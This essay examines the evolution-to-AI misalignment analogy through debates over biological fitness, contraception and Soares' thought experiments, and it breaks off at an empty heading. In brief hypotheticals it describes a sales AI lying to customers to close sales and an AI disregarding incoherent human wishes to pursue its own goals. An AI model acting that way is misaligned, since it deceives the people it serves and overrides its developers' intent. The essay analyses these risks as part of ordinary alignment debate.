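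Suppose the breeder's taste changes, and the same rules now favour dark moths. All 16 moths with two dark copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 mixed ones and 18 of the 36 with two light copies. The light allele's fitness falls to 30, the dark allele's rises to 42.5, and the light share drops from 60% to about 51%. The dark allele is now the fitter one because the breeder's preference changed. Since the arithmetic is the same when birds do the choosing, Sotala infers that natural selection also favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

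Kimbrough reached a similar view of fitness in 1980. Kimbrough treats each of four definitions of fitness, including Thoday's and Hamilton's, as a measure of the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. The argument from traits therefore holds however biologists settle their dispute, because whichever definition they chose would still measure the intensity of selection.

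Zack M. Davis makes the same point with cows in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia observes that we say farmers breed cows for milk, although one could insist that they breed them for fitness, since the fit cows are by definition the ones that get to breed. If we describe nature as we describe farmers, Simplicia says, then selection optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, acquire allies and avoid disease.

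Some philosophers of biology define selection in terms of traits for reasons unrelated to AI. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, defends this approach with an example from Elliott Sober. A population has two types, one more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. Out of 100 of the first type, disease kills 40 and predators kill 10. Out of 100 of the second, disease kills 10 and predators kill 40. Fifty of each survive, and the survivors breed equally well. If selection is defined as a difference in overall fitness, there is no selection here, although disease and predators are both killing selectively. On Jeler's preferred definition, selection acts on a trait whenever differences in that trait contribute to differences in reproductive success.

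That definition still includes reproductive success, however. Disease resistance and skill at escaping predators are very different traits, but both count as objects of selection because both affect how many offspring an animal leaves. The main reply to Sotala starts from this point.

### Do the traits have anything in common?

Sotala's best evidence that they don't is a textbook example about bacteria. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their neighbours, along with an antidote to protect themselves. Making each one takes energy. Suppose that a bacterium leaves 10 descendants a day if nothing interferes, that making the toxin and making the antidote each reduce that number by one, and that being near a toxin producer without the antidote reduces it by five.

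| Prevailing type | Its descendants | Type that replaces it | Its descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes neither, next to a toxin producer | 5 | Makes toxin and antidote | 8 |
| Makes toxin and antidote | 8 | Makes only the antidote | 9 |
| Makes only the antidote | 9 | Makes neither | 10 |

When the last type has taken over, the whole population is defenceless again and the cycle can restart. Selection first favours making the toxin and then not making it. The average number of descendants goes from 10 to 8 to 9 and back to 10, so the bacteria end up no better off. Sotala sees a series of traits that selection favours for a while and then removes, with no fixed target.

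A commenter under Sotala's post replies that the traits natural selection favours are not arbitrary. A breeder could pick "light" or "dark" at random and then breed moths of that colour, so the choice of colour would determine fitness. In nature, the environment determines which moths survive and reproduce, and that determines which colour is favoured. The commenter therefore thinks survival and reproduction describe what natural selection optimizes better than any rule about colour does.

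This reply is convincing, as a small change to the example shows. If pale moths became sickly, the breeder would nurse them and go on picking pale ones. If pale moths became sickly in a wood, selection might well turn against paleness, even if the birds still looked for the same colours. The breeder uses colour to decide which moths reproduce, but nothing in the wood keeps colour fixed as the target. In the table, too, toxin production comes and goes, but at every step the type with more descendants replaces the type with fewer.

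Defenders can also include the changing environment in a single rule. When an animal's home alternates between cold and warm periods, selection favours long fur and then short fur, but throughout it favours growing long fur when it is cold and short fur otherwise. The equivalent rule for the bacteria would be to make toxin and antidote among defenceless neighbours, only the antidote among toxin producers, and neither among bacteria that make only the antidote. With the numbers above, a bacterium that followed this rule would outgrow the prevailing type at every stage, provided that sensing its neighbours reduced its output by less than one descendant a day.

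The proviso matters because sensing takes energy, unused genes decay, and a lineage that lives in the cold for long enough loses its adaptations to heat. No genome contains the full rule for every environment, which would be fitness written out as an endless list of instructions. The folding shows that traits can change while the criterion stays constant. It doesn't show that any organism has ever contained that criterion, and defenders of the analogy would be the least likely to claim that one has.

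Sotala and the commenter also argued about AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. The commenter noted that a tactic may earn rewards early in training and stop earning them once opponents learn to counter it, even though the program is still learning to win. Sotala thought the bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and is then rewarded for losing. But this treats a change in which tactic works as a change in what is rewarded. Making toxin is a tactic, like a Go opening that opponents have learned to counter, and leaving fewer descendants never gave the bacteria an advantage.

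Sotala has a better point about what ends up in the mind. AlphaGo's training always pushed it towards one kind of board position. Human evolution produced a mixture of motives, some of which lead to offspring directly, like wanting children, and some very indirectly, like wanting to make great art. Even if selection always followed one criterion, it did not work by making people better and better at reasoning about how to meet that criterion.

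### Whether humans still do what selection favoured

If the traits are the right measure, people today seem much less misaligned. They still seek sex, protect children and feel jealous. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. Even computer games appeal to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence. On this description, people who have small families because they also care about other things are weighing several motives that selection gave them, as foragers did.

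Another commenter under Sotala's post worried that this claim was true by definition, like saying that selection favoured having two eyes and people have two eyes, and asked what observation could count against it. The commenter then suggested that humans could have lost their ancestral values in the modern environment, but mostly haven't. *The Standard Analogy* has a sharper version, in which aliens study early humans and try to predict how they will behave once they have advanced technology. Simplicia thinks the aliens could have predicted that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than allele frequencies. That prediction could have turned out false, and a list of traits supports it better than the single word "fitness" does.

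Critics complain that fitness has too many definitions, but the list of traits they would replace it with has at least as many, because each trait can be described in several ways. Doomimir mentions breeders who selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. "Lays many eggs" and "lays more eggs than the hens around her" were both fair descriptions of the chosen hens, but only the second would have warned the breeders about bullying. Sober distinguishes selection *for* the property that caused the success from selection *of* whatever kind of animal becomes more common as a result. Breeders can find out by experiment which property of a hen was selected for, but nobody can rerun the Stone Age to learn whether the selection behind human love of children was for wanting babies, for responding to a baby's face or for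 caring about whoever sleeps in the same shelter.

The commenter who defended survival and reproduction accepts that humans still have the drives that selection favoured, but thinks the analogy never needed new drives, because old ones can have new consequences. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, produce a fixed action. With others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, people reason about how to act, so their behaviour can suddenly become unprecedented. For example, nobody could wipe out a disease for almost all of history, until people with the same ancient motives eradicated smallpox.

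Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the eradication of smallpox, and would probably have cheered if they heard that magicians had worked hard to destroy a disease for ever. This is a good answer to anyone who says that human values have become unrecognizable, so it counts against the strong version of the analogy. It doesn't count against the weak version, because even if a taste for sucralose is the same old love of sweetness, sucralose still provides no energy.

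### Two meanings of "gene"

The 2026 post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the claim, which it attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies of a particular molecule as possible. Biologists use "gene" in two senses. A Mendelian gene is whatever accounts for an inherited difference, such as pale wings rather than dark ones. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working RNA molecule. The post argues that natural selection operates on Mendelian genes.

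Two animals with a billion cells each can illustrate the difference. One doubles the DNA in every cell and has no young. The other keeps the usual amount and raises one offspring of the same size, which gets half its DNA from each parent. If a normal cell's DNA is one unit, the childless animal has two billion units of its own DNA. The parent has one billion in its own body and half a billion in its offspring's. The childless animal is ahead by a count of molecules, but it contributes nothing to the next generation's allele shares.

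If selection favoured sheer quantity of DNA, we would expect organisms to stockpile it. The post points out that an extra copy or two of the genome in each cell would be a very small burden for many animals. Yet animals generally make no more DNA than they need, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. Exceptions include viruses and the stretches of DNA that copy themselves from place to place within a genome.

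According to the next passage the post discusses, people may care about passing on some of their traits, but it is doubtful that they care about genes specifically. If a gene is a heritable difference, though, passing on traits is passing on genes, and someone who hopes that a daughter will have her grandmother's singing voice is hoping for roughly what selection favours. This is true even if the person has never heard of DNA, which was unknown before the 19th century. The definition of a gene also affects Doomimir's claim in *The Standard Analogy* that the link between human motives and fitness would break completely if people moved their minds onto computers. It would break if fitness were measured by counting DNA molecules. But if the computerized people had descendants who inherited their traits, selection could continue without any DNA.

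So far the post is right, but it goes on to claim that most humans want their genes to spread because they want a future with many people similar to themselves. This overlooks the word "difference" in "heritable difference". Selection changes the share of one allele relative to its alternatives. A childless woman who campaigns for better maternity wards may help ensure that there are plenty of humans in 2200, all with two eyes and a capacity for language. But unless the wards help carriers of her alleles more than they help everyone else, her campaign does not change the allele shares. A person can therefore care about the future of humanity and be completely indifferent to their own genes in either sense.

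Soares's thought experiment, in which someone offers to turn your atoms into an entity that promotes your genes, gives a similar result. The offer is ambiguous, because the entity might fill tanks with your DNA or raise thousands of children with your nose and temper. The second outcome is much better by the standard of natural selection. Specifying it makes the question fairer, but most people would probably still refuse.

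Agreement among biologists on any of the five candidate maximands would not affect this argument, because a body doesn't gain fitness under any of them by packing extra DNA into its cells. Grafen and Nowak disagree about a good deal, but neither thinks an animal gains fitness that way. The ambiguity comes from how some AI writers describe evolution, and they can fix it by saying "heritable differences" instead of "molecules". The post itself accepts the weak version of the analogy. One commenter, who liked the point about DNA, added that the number of babies people have is easy to measure and is far better than chance but far below the maximum. The commenter thought it was a matter of interpretation whether to call that aligned or misaligned.

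## The view that every candidate measure gives the same verdict on contraception

The commenter who called human baby production far below the maximum didn't say which definition of fitness they were using, but the judgement may not depend on the definition. People might draw the line for a tall man at 1.80, 1.85 or 1.90 metres, but a man of 2.10 metres is tall wherever they draw it. Philosophers who study vagueness call a statement supertrue if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise.

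Defenders of the evolution analogy can reason about fitness in the same way. The critics are right that biologists haven't agreed on what selection maximizes, if anything. But if a woman who uses contraception to have fewer children lowers her fitness on every serious definition, she falls short whichever definition is correct. This reasoning could go wrong if people use different comparison groups. The tall man may not be tall for a basketball centre, so people agree about him only while they compare him with the same group. Fitness is also relative, so the verdict on the woman could depend on whom we compare her with.

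### Remarks that come close

Nobody in the debate seems to have gone through the measures one at a time, so the full argument has to be reconstructed from shorter remarks. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, comes closest. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, TekhneMakre says that people obviously fail to maximize their genes' relative frequency in the next generation, given their opportunities. This claim covers only gene-frequency change, but TekhneMakre links that measure to inclusive fitness in a comment under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. There, TekhneMakre says that counting your descendants, plus your relatives' descendants weighted by relatedness, reasonably approximates your genes' share of the population unless your actions noticeably change the population's total size.

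Cannell uses the phrase "by any reasonable measure" to support the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are enormously successful. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly calls humans somewhat aligned to the task of propagating their genes "by any reasonable metric". Cannell is counting the whole species and TekhneMakre is judging individuals, so both could be right. Still, it is easy to use the phrase without calculating any of the measures.

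### One case, measured five ways

Suppose 1,000 women have easy access to contraception. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count only their daughters. Nine hundred of the women are of the established type and raise an average of 0.8 daughters each. The other hundred carry an allele that leads them to use less contraception, perhaps by making them want babies more, and they raise an average of 1.2. We also assume for now that daughters always take after their mothers in this respect.

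The next generation has 720 women of the established type and 120 carriers, so the population has shrunk to 840 while the carriers' share has risen from 10% to 14.3%. The standard formula for relative fitness, as given by Smith and colleagues, produces the same result. It multiplies a type's share by its relative fitness and divides by the population's average relative fitness. If the established type has a relative fitness of 1, the carriers have 1.5 and the average is 1.05, so the carriers' new share is 0.1 × 1.5 / 1.05 = 0.143. If these rates continue, the carriers are in the majority after six generations, when the population has fallen to about 535 and starts to grow again.

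| Measure | Carriers (less contraception) | Established type |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime reproductive success, in daughters | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Inclusive fitness, if nobody helps relatives | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of all women after one generation | up from 10% to 14.3% | down from 90% to 85.7% |
| Growth rate per generation | ln 1.2 = +0.182 | ln 0.8 = −0.223 |
| Chance that a woman's female line never dies out | about 31% | 0 |

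The carriers do better in every row. Invasion fitness is based on the growth rates, which differ by ln 1.5, so the rare type gains on the established one by 0.405 per generation.

The last row is a version of Thodayan fitness. A line that averages fewer than one daughter per woman eventually dies out. For the carriers, suppose that the number of daughters per woman follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. The line's chance of survival, x, then satisfies x = 1 − e^(−1.2x), which gives 0.31. All else being equal, Thoday's measure therefore favours the same women as the others. The 0.31 is not a forecast for Thoday's 100 million years, since no birth rate stays constant for that long.

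Real children get half their genes from their fathers, which slows the change but doesn't reverse it. Suppose there are also 1,000 men, that 100 women and 100 men have one copy of the allele each, and that it affects only the women's behaviour. The women who carry it have 2.4 children each, counting sons, and the other women have 1.6. Carriers pass their copy to half their children, so the 100 women pass on 120 copies. The 100 male carriers marry at random, average 1.68 children each and pass on 84 copies. The 1,680 children therefore have 204 copies, or 12.1 per hundred, up from 10 per hundred in their parents' generation.

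Inclusive fitness could favour the established type if its women used their free time to help relatives, but the help would have to be very effective. A woman who forgoes three children to help her full siblings increases her inclusive fitness only if they raise more than six extra children between them, because six would just offset her loss (½ × 6 = 3). The threshold is 12 extra children for half-siblings and 24 for cousins. Folk inclusive fitness has the same thresholds because it gives relatives' extra children the same weights.

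In the case above, a woman of the established type has 0.4 fewer daughters than a carrier, so her siblings would have to raise more than 0.8 extra daughters to make up for it. If she has one sister, who would otherwise raise 0.8 daughters, that sister would have to raise more than 1.6. Where most people use contraception, siblings are scarce and probably use it too.

### Fewer births, more survivors

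All this assumes that contraception reduces the number of children who grow up, which it doesn't always do. Suppose a forager could have six children close together, with 40% surviving, or four further apart, with 75% surviving. She would raise an average of 2.4 children with the short gaps and 3 with the long ones. A pill that lengthened the gaps would increase her lifetime reproductive success, and the other measures would normally increase too.

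In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Sotala objects that contraception is a poor example of a break with evolution, because people limited their families long before it existed. Some foragers practise infanticide, and a newborn will die without active care. Family size has also tended to follow the economic value of children, who are a burden to foragers and an asset to farmers. In the comments, gwern replies that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because the mother still goes through a dangerous, energy-intensive pregnancy, and that contraception has had huge effects wherever people have adopted it. They disagree mainly about how new the behaviour is, which doesn't determine whether it lowers or raises fitness.

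Parents today might be making a trade like the forager's. Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, says that some people delay having children to find a better partner, or to give their children a healthier and more comfortable start. tailcalled replies that children are now so safe that keeping them alive takes little extra effort, and that parents put far more into each child than fitness would justify. Having two children instead of three leads to more grandchildren only if each of the two has more than 1.5 times as many children as each of the three would have had. Only family records over several generations can show whether that happens.

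### When everyone has equally few children

Without the allele, all 1,000 women average 0.8 daughters, and the differences between them come from luck, income and other things unconnected with their genes. In the Price equation, the covariance between any allele and the number of offspring is then zero, apart from chance, and so is the change in gene frequencies. The number of women falls by a fifth each generation, but each allele's share stays the same. The shares would also stay the same if every woman raised three daughters, so this measure alone cannot distinguish a population that is dying out from one that is tripling each generation.

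We can judge the women by gene-frequency change only if we compare them with a variant that could exist among them. If one woman had a new allele that led her to raise 1.2 daughters while her neighbours raised 0.8, the allele would tend to spread. In that sense the neighbours fall short, even if no such woman has been born. TekhneMakre's phrase about opportunities implies such a comparison. Later in the dialogue, TekhneMakre says explicitly that misalignment today has to be judged by how much fitness modern people could get if they behaved anything like fitness maximizers.

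Cannell objects in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that failure to reproduce is normal. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works because some fail. Cannell says it makes no difference to evolution whether an animal died young or chose not to breed. TekhneMakre answers that the reason matters for judging what the individual was trying to do, and asks whether it would obviously have reproduced more if it had tried. That question makes sense for a healthy couple who could afford a third child but don't want one, though not for a seedling that lands on bare rock.

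The answer still depends on which options we count. Under Sotala's post, gwern gives the extreme example of sperm donation, pointing out that some donors have hundreds of children. gwern says an ordinary man who doesn't donate is passing up a fitness increase of more than 10,000%. That is about right for a man with two children who could have had 200 more. Another commenter estimates that donating over the internet costs about $125 each time and has a 10% chance of leading to pregnancy, or about $1,250 per pregnancy.

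In a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Martin Randall notes that sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants and that customers then pass over many of the men accepted. Suppose a bank accepts 5%, customers choose half of those, and each chosen donor has 200 children. An applicant would then gain five children on average, which would still more than triple the total for a man who has two.

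Donating sperm can give one man more children, but it wouldn't raise the average if every man did it. Every child has one biological father, so unless women have more children in total, each extra child for a donor means one fewer for other men. The comparison with a rare variant therefore shows which behaviour would spread, but not how many children everyone could have by adopting it.

### When the population is growing or shrinking

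Invasion fitness is designed for comparisons with a rare variant, but the standard version assumes a stable population. Under that assumption, the established women exactly replace themselves, so any variant with a growth rate above zero becomes more common relative to them. Modern human populations are far from stable. Their sizes and birth rates have changed greatly within single lifetimes, and a daughter may raise her children under quite different conditions from her mother's.

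Suppose the carriers in the earlier case raised 0.9 daughters instead of 1.2. Their growth rate would be ln 0.9 = −0.105, so by the usual test they could not invade. But the established type is shrinking faster, at −0.223, so the carriers' share would keep rising until both types died out. A simple fix is to subtract the established type's rate from the carriers' rate, which gives +0.118. Invasion fitness and gene-frequency change then both favour the carriers again.

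The timing of births is harder to deal with. Compare women who raise an average of 1.5 daughters at age 20 with women who raise an average of 1.8 at age 38. The later mothers have higher lifetime reproductive success. But if daughters follow their mothers' pattern, the early mothers' lines grow by 2.0% a year (ln 1.5 / 20) and the later mothers' by 1.5% (ln 1.8 / 38). After 380 years, an early mother has on average about 2,200 female-line descendants in the 19th generation, while a later mother has about 360 in the tenth.

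The two measures would still agree about which newcomers spread in a stable population, where the newcomer's rival exactly replaces itself. A line that averages more than one daughter per woman grows at any age of motherhood, and a line that averages fewer than one shrinks. If the rival is growing or shrinking, the measures can disagree. Smith and colleagues note that neither measure can be calculated from the other when generations overlap, and that the better predictor of invasion depends on the stage of life at which crowding limits numbers.

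In a shrinking population, contraception can reduce fitness measured by lifetime reproductive success but increase it measured by growth rate. Suppose women who don't use contraception raise an average of 0.8 daughters at age 20, and women who use it to delay motherhood raise 0.7 at age 38. Contraception has reduced lifetime reproductive success by an eighth. Yet the early line shrinks by 1.1% a year and the later line by only 0.9%, because the later line goes through fewer generations in the same time. If each line starts with 1,000 women, the generation born after 380 years has about 14 women in the early line and 28 in the later one.

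This is a counterexample to the claim that contraception lowers fitness on every measure. If the tendency to delay motherhood were heritable and the population kept declining, an allele for using contraception would spread. The advantage depends on the decline, because in a stable population, women who averaged 0.7 daughters would become a smaller share of the population however late they had them. The delay must also be very long. If these women had children at 30 instead of 20, their type would still shrink by about 1.2% a year, slightly faster than the early mothers.

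Comparisons between generations are harder still. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether natural selection in general favours relative fitness at all. A commenter replies that relative fitness is absolute fitness rewritten, as long as population size is constant. When it isn't, the two measures can rank women from different periods in opposite orders. Suppose a woman raised two daughters when the average was three, and her great-granddaughter raises one when the average is 0.8. The great-grandmother had twice the absolute fitness, but her relative fitness was 2 / 3 = 0.67, while her great-granddaughter's is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

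Yudkowsky's claim that humans broke with inclusive reproductive fitness when modern technology arrived is a comparison across time. The case of the 1,000 women doesn't support it, because those women all live at the same time. The case supports the narrower claim that, among people alive today, those with fewer surviving children generally pass on fewer copies of their genes.

### Which measures count

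The disagreements so far have come from population growth and timing, but others depend on which measures belong on the list. Suppose a childless woman helps her two sisters, and each sister raises three more children than she would have without the help. The helper's inclusive fitness is ½ × 6 = 3, which is higher than that of a woman who raises two children and helps nobody. But her lifetime reproductive success is zero, and she has no chance of leaving descendants 100 million years from now. If she used contraception to be free to help, it raised her inclusive fitness but left her with no direct descendants.

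A defender could reasonably reply that a plain count of offspring was never an acceptable measure for animals that help their relatives, because it would give every sterile worker ant a fitness of zero. But agreement between measures is less impressive if defenders remove any measure that gives a different result. It would be better to say openly that the argument applies to people who don't make up for having fewer children by helping kin.

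Inclusive fitness and gene-frequency change can also differ when someone affects the whole population, the situation TekhneMakre mentioned. Suppose a childless doctor's work allows each of 1,000 families to raise three children instead of two, and one of them is her sister's family. If we credit the doctor with half of her sister's extra child, her inclusive fitness rises by ½. But her sister's family would have had 2 of 2,000 children without her work and now has 3 of 3,000, so the doctor's alleles have gained no share.

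Another condition is that inheritance is fair. A parent with one copy of an allele normally passes it to half of their children, but a genetic element called a gene drive reaches nearly all of them. A commenter under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* notes that gene drives can take over a population even when they seriously harm inclusive fitness. Suppose people normally have two children, but carriers of a drive use more contraception and have 1.5. Someone with one copy of an ordinary allele passes on one copy on average, and a carrier of the drive passes on nearly 1.5. The drive would spread while rare, even though its carriers had fewer children than other people.

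Some people would add the number of DNA molecules to the list. In the comments under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, TurnTrout calls inclusive fitness under-defined, because our ancestors' history is consistent both with selection for genomes and with selection for any relevant pattern of information in them. Counting molecules would give a different result from the five candidates in odd cases, like the childless animal in the previous section that doubled its DNA. But ordinary contraception lowers this count too, because a woman who forgoes children ends up with less of her DNA in the world than if she had raised them.

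Adding ideas to the list of measures would weaken this view more. A commenter called averros argues that any definition of human fitness is meaningless unless it includes ideas, since culture evolves alongside genes and much faster. A childless teacher with thousands of pupils might then have higher fitness than a mother of six. Counting ideas could be a good way to describe what people spread, but none of the biologists' five candidates does so. It would also change the analogy, which is about the process that built human brains by selecting among genes.

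### How far the agreement goes

Contraception therefore lowers fitness on all five measures when it leaves a woman with fewer surviving children than similar women could raise under the same conditions and at similar ages. This also requires that her help to relatives doesn't make up the difference, that her children don't make it up by having larger families, and that the alleles involved are inherited fairly. If nobody around her has more children, the comparison has to include women who could exist but don't. A couple probably meets these conditions if they stop at one child, could easily raise three, and give their siblings no more help than other people do. A woman who delays motherhood or devotes herself to her nieces may not meet them.

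This is nearly enough for the weak version of the analogy. The critics asked which quantity people are failing to maximize, and that couple falls short on all five measures. It could still be true that selection never maximizes any of them.

The strong version holds only if the shortfall is very large, and its size depends on the measure. In the case of the 1,000 women, the established type has a third fewer daughters than the carriers, but its share of the population falls by only 4.3 percentage points in a generation. By Thoday's measure the loss is total, because the established type has no chance of lasting forever, while the carriers have a 31% chance. The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. A man with two children has two thirds as many as a neighbour with three, and about 1% as many as a sperm donor with 200.

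## The view that the analogy needs no maximand

Some defenders of the analogy prefer not to rely on any of the five measures. They grant that evolution has no goal and that biologists may never agree on what selection maximizes, if anything. They keep the argument because they think it requires only that selection favoured one thing in our ancestors and that people now want something else.

### Selected for one thing, trying to do another

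TekhneMakre came to this view after conceding part of an argument in the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* TekhneMakre began by defending the usual claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. Jacob Cannell, who thinks humans are a great success by evolution's measure, treated fitness as evolution's utility function, a score that ranks possible outcomes. TekhneMakre decided that evolution has no such function, because it doesn't plan ahead. That would mean evolution has no goal for humans to act against.

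Cannell objected that evolution does optimize, since it pushes populations in a definite direction. TekhneMakre agreed, but compared evolution to a program that searches for computer-chip layouts with short delays. The program finds an exceptionally fast layout among a vast number of slow ones, so it certainly optimizes. But it has no preferences about the world outside the chip and does nothing to bring about one future rather than another. People do have such preferences, and TekhneMakre gives the example of wanting a flourishing civilization across many galaxies whose members make art and understand one another.

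TekhneMakre therefore split misalignment into two relationships:

- An agent is *selection-misaligned* if a powerful process selected it for X, but it tries to achieve some Y that doesn't look like X.
- An agent is *values-misaligned* if another agent made it and it tramples its maker's goals.

On these definitions, humans are selection-misaligned with the process that produced them, but they can't be values-misaligned with it, because evolution isn't an agent.

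An AI could be either or both. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant on the number of sales it closes. If the assistant ends up wanting friendly chats because they used to lead to sales, it is selection-misaligned. If it wants sales and lies to customers to get them, it has the goal the company selected for but goes against the company's wish to deal honestly. Only the assistant that wants friendly chats resembles the human case.

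People mostly fear values-misalignment from AI, and evolution provides no example of that. TekhneMakre connects the two by pointing out that developers keep changes that do something impressive and patch whatever goes noticeably wrong. These criteria can produce a very capable AI without giving it the developers' long-run goals. The human case supports one step of this argument, that selecting for something doesn't make an agent want it. It doesn't settle whether the AI would then pursue its actual goals at the expense of ours.

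TekhneMakre is referring to selection along the human line of descent. The general tendency of self-copying patterns to become common contributed very little to the design of humans.

A reader of the dialogue commented that nobody can be misaligned with natural selection, because it is "just what's happening". That is true if misalignment means a conflict of values, but it would also be true of gradient descent, which, as a commenter under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes, has no goals either. The commenter compares the developers who start a training run to an alien who seeded Earth with its first replicator four billion years ago, and whose hopes made no difference to what selection then produced.

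### If evolution wanted nothing

Soares makes a similar concession in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He calls it "ultimately nonsense" to ask whether natural selection "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome. But this doesn't reassure him, because he thinks we wouldn't much care even if evolution could shout at us to stick to the genes, and he expects an AI to see us the same way by default. It might notice that humans would dislike its plans on some interpretations of what they want, conclude that they are too incoherent to have clear goals, and carry on. Even if the goals were clear, he adds, it wouldn't particularly care.

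As a prediction about AI, this assumes what the analogy is meant to show. An AI that cared about people would try to make sense of their muddled wishes, as a good nurse does with a confused patient. It works better as a reply to the critics, because a system can still miss a vague target. Suppose a thousand people rate a chatbot's answers, and half like bluntness while half like tact. The raters as a group have no single preferred style, but a chatbot that tells someone to drink bleach has still failed all of them.

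Soares uses thought experiments to show that people's motives miss the target. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module. The module would do what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as making you settle in safe places with plenty of food, but by calculation and with more foresight. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the person will make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Soares would refuse. He asks readers who feel like protesting whether they are really estimating how many children and nephews they would lose.

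This thought experiment doesn't depend on which measure of fitness we choose. Most people would probably refuse the module even if it would raise their fitness on all five measures. Some might refuse only because they distrust the surgeon, so Soares asks for their reasons as well as their answer.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting under the same post, points out that a sense of beauty may help people recognize healthy mates and good places to live, and doubts that its other uses reduce fitness much. That may be right, but it concerns only how much fitness people end up with. Someone who turns down extra fitness to keep enjoying mountains values the mountains for their own sake, however little fitness they lose by it.

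### Dispositions inherited from the past

Evolutionary psychologists explain why people's motives differ from what selection favoured. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist Tooby and the psychologist Cosmides criticize researchers who explain a behaviour by showing that it maximizes fitness today, because this confuses evolution's supposed goal with the organism's. They argue that past selection built mechanisms that produce behaviour now, whether or not that behaviour still increases fitness. An organism, they write, "blindly executes the programs it inherits".

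Their main example is incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favoured people who avoided having children with close relatives. Our ancestors had no genetic tests, but children who spent their first years in close contact were usually related. Humans therefore seem to have evolved a mechanism that treats early closeness as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual interest later.

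On Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that reduces sexual interest between people raised together. Being raised together had once indicated kinship, and the mechanism still responded to it on the kibbutzim, where it no longer did. This explanation doesn't require the lack of interest to have any benefit there. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would look for a hidden advantage, perhaps that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides warn that such a story can always be found.

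We can accept this explanation without knowing how many grandchildren the kibbutz marriages would have produced. In a footnote, Tooby and Cosmides even deny that fitness is a property of individuals, because different sets of genes in one body can spread in different ways. For example, the few genes outside the cell nucleus normally come only from the mother, so her sons don't pass them on. Tooby and Cosmides assign fitness to genes and inherited designs instead, and their account of human motives works just as well.

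Ben Pace, another commenter under Soares's post, tests this account against the idea that people maximize fitness. A woman could now have her eggs removed and pay other women to bear the children. Pace guesses that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few tens of thousands. If people were maximizing fitness, there would be an enormous market for this, and there isn't. Tekofsky replies that any woman who tried it would face a fierce backlash, which might also hurt her children's prospects. That could explain why few women do it, but not why so few seem to wish they could.

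### How loosely X can be specified

The claim that humans were selected for X but don't want X still depends on some X. Defenders can leave X vague, but if they define it too precisely, the claim becomes trivial. Suppose X is the expected logarithm of a rare variant's growth rate. Nobody in the Stone Age wanted that. A man who would do anything for more grandchildren doesn't want it either, but calling him misaligned for that reason would be pedantic.

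Other choices of X make the misalignment nearly disappear. If X is the list of traits that selection favoured, as Sotala prefers, most people still pursue much of it. The choice of X also affects whether our ancestors could have wanted it. Quintin Pope argues in the comments on Soares's post that they had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could never have favoured people who wanted it. James Payor replies that they could think about having many descendants or a powerful family, and that Payor's own values include some of these ideas.

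In practice, TekhneMakre takes X to be something close to "having as many descendants as you can", which a few people do pursue. In the dialogue, TekhneMakre accepts three probable examples: the most prolific sperm donors, a doctor who committed crimes to father more children, and women who freely choose to have a dozen children. A rich man with a large family doesn't qualify if he could have had far more children by donating sperm and never tried. Because some people pass this test, most people's failure to pass it is informative.

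"Having many descendants" is precise enough for the weak version, which needs only an X that explains which ancestral genes spread and that differs from what people now want. Even if nobody has settled how to count nieces or early births, we can tell that what people want differs from having many descendants, but we can't say by how much.

The strong version needs that distance, but the distance depends on what X is, as another of Soares's thought experiments shows. Soares asks whether you fundamentally care that your children have genomes, and whether you would protest that moving them from biology to silicon destroyed almost all the value at stake. Suppose a mother would value her children's lives nine tenths as much after the move. If X is the spread of DNA, the move destroys all of X but only a tenth of what she values, so her goal is very far from X. If X is the spread of heritable traits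 in any material, the move need not destroy any of it, so her goal may be quite close to X, even though her feelings are the same in both cases.

TurnTrout, who complained about this ambiguity, notes that Soares seems to acknowledge it later in the post. The concession doesn't undermine the weak version, but it leaves the strong version without a baseline to measure from.

Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people don't optimize for inclusive fitness. He calls it more controversial that the future would go badly if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. He supports the second claim with a general argument about optimization. The best outcome for a goal often lies at an extreme, where goals that look alike in ordinary conditions can differ widely. For example, sweetness and energy mostly went together until people invented sucralose.

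TurnTrout objects that this proves too much. Suppose a copy of you also valued coffee, enough to spend $40 a month on it. By Soares's reasoning, the two of you would become badly misaligned as soon as either gained enough power, which seems absurd. The objection is a good one because some mismatches do more harm than others. The copy can buy its coffee and spend everything else on the goals you share, whereas someone who lives on sucralose starves. Soares could still be right that an AI's goals would be more like the sucralose than the coffee, but then the strong version rests on a general theory of optimization, and the human case only illustrates it.

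### What people say they want

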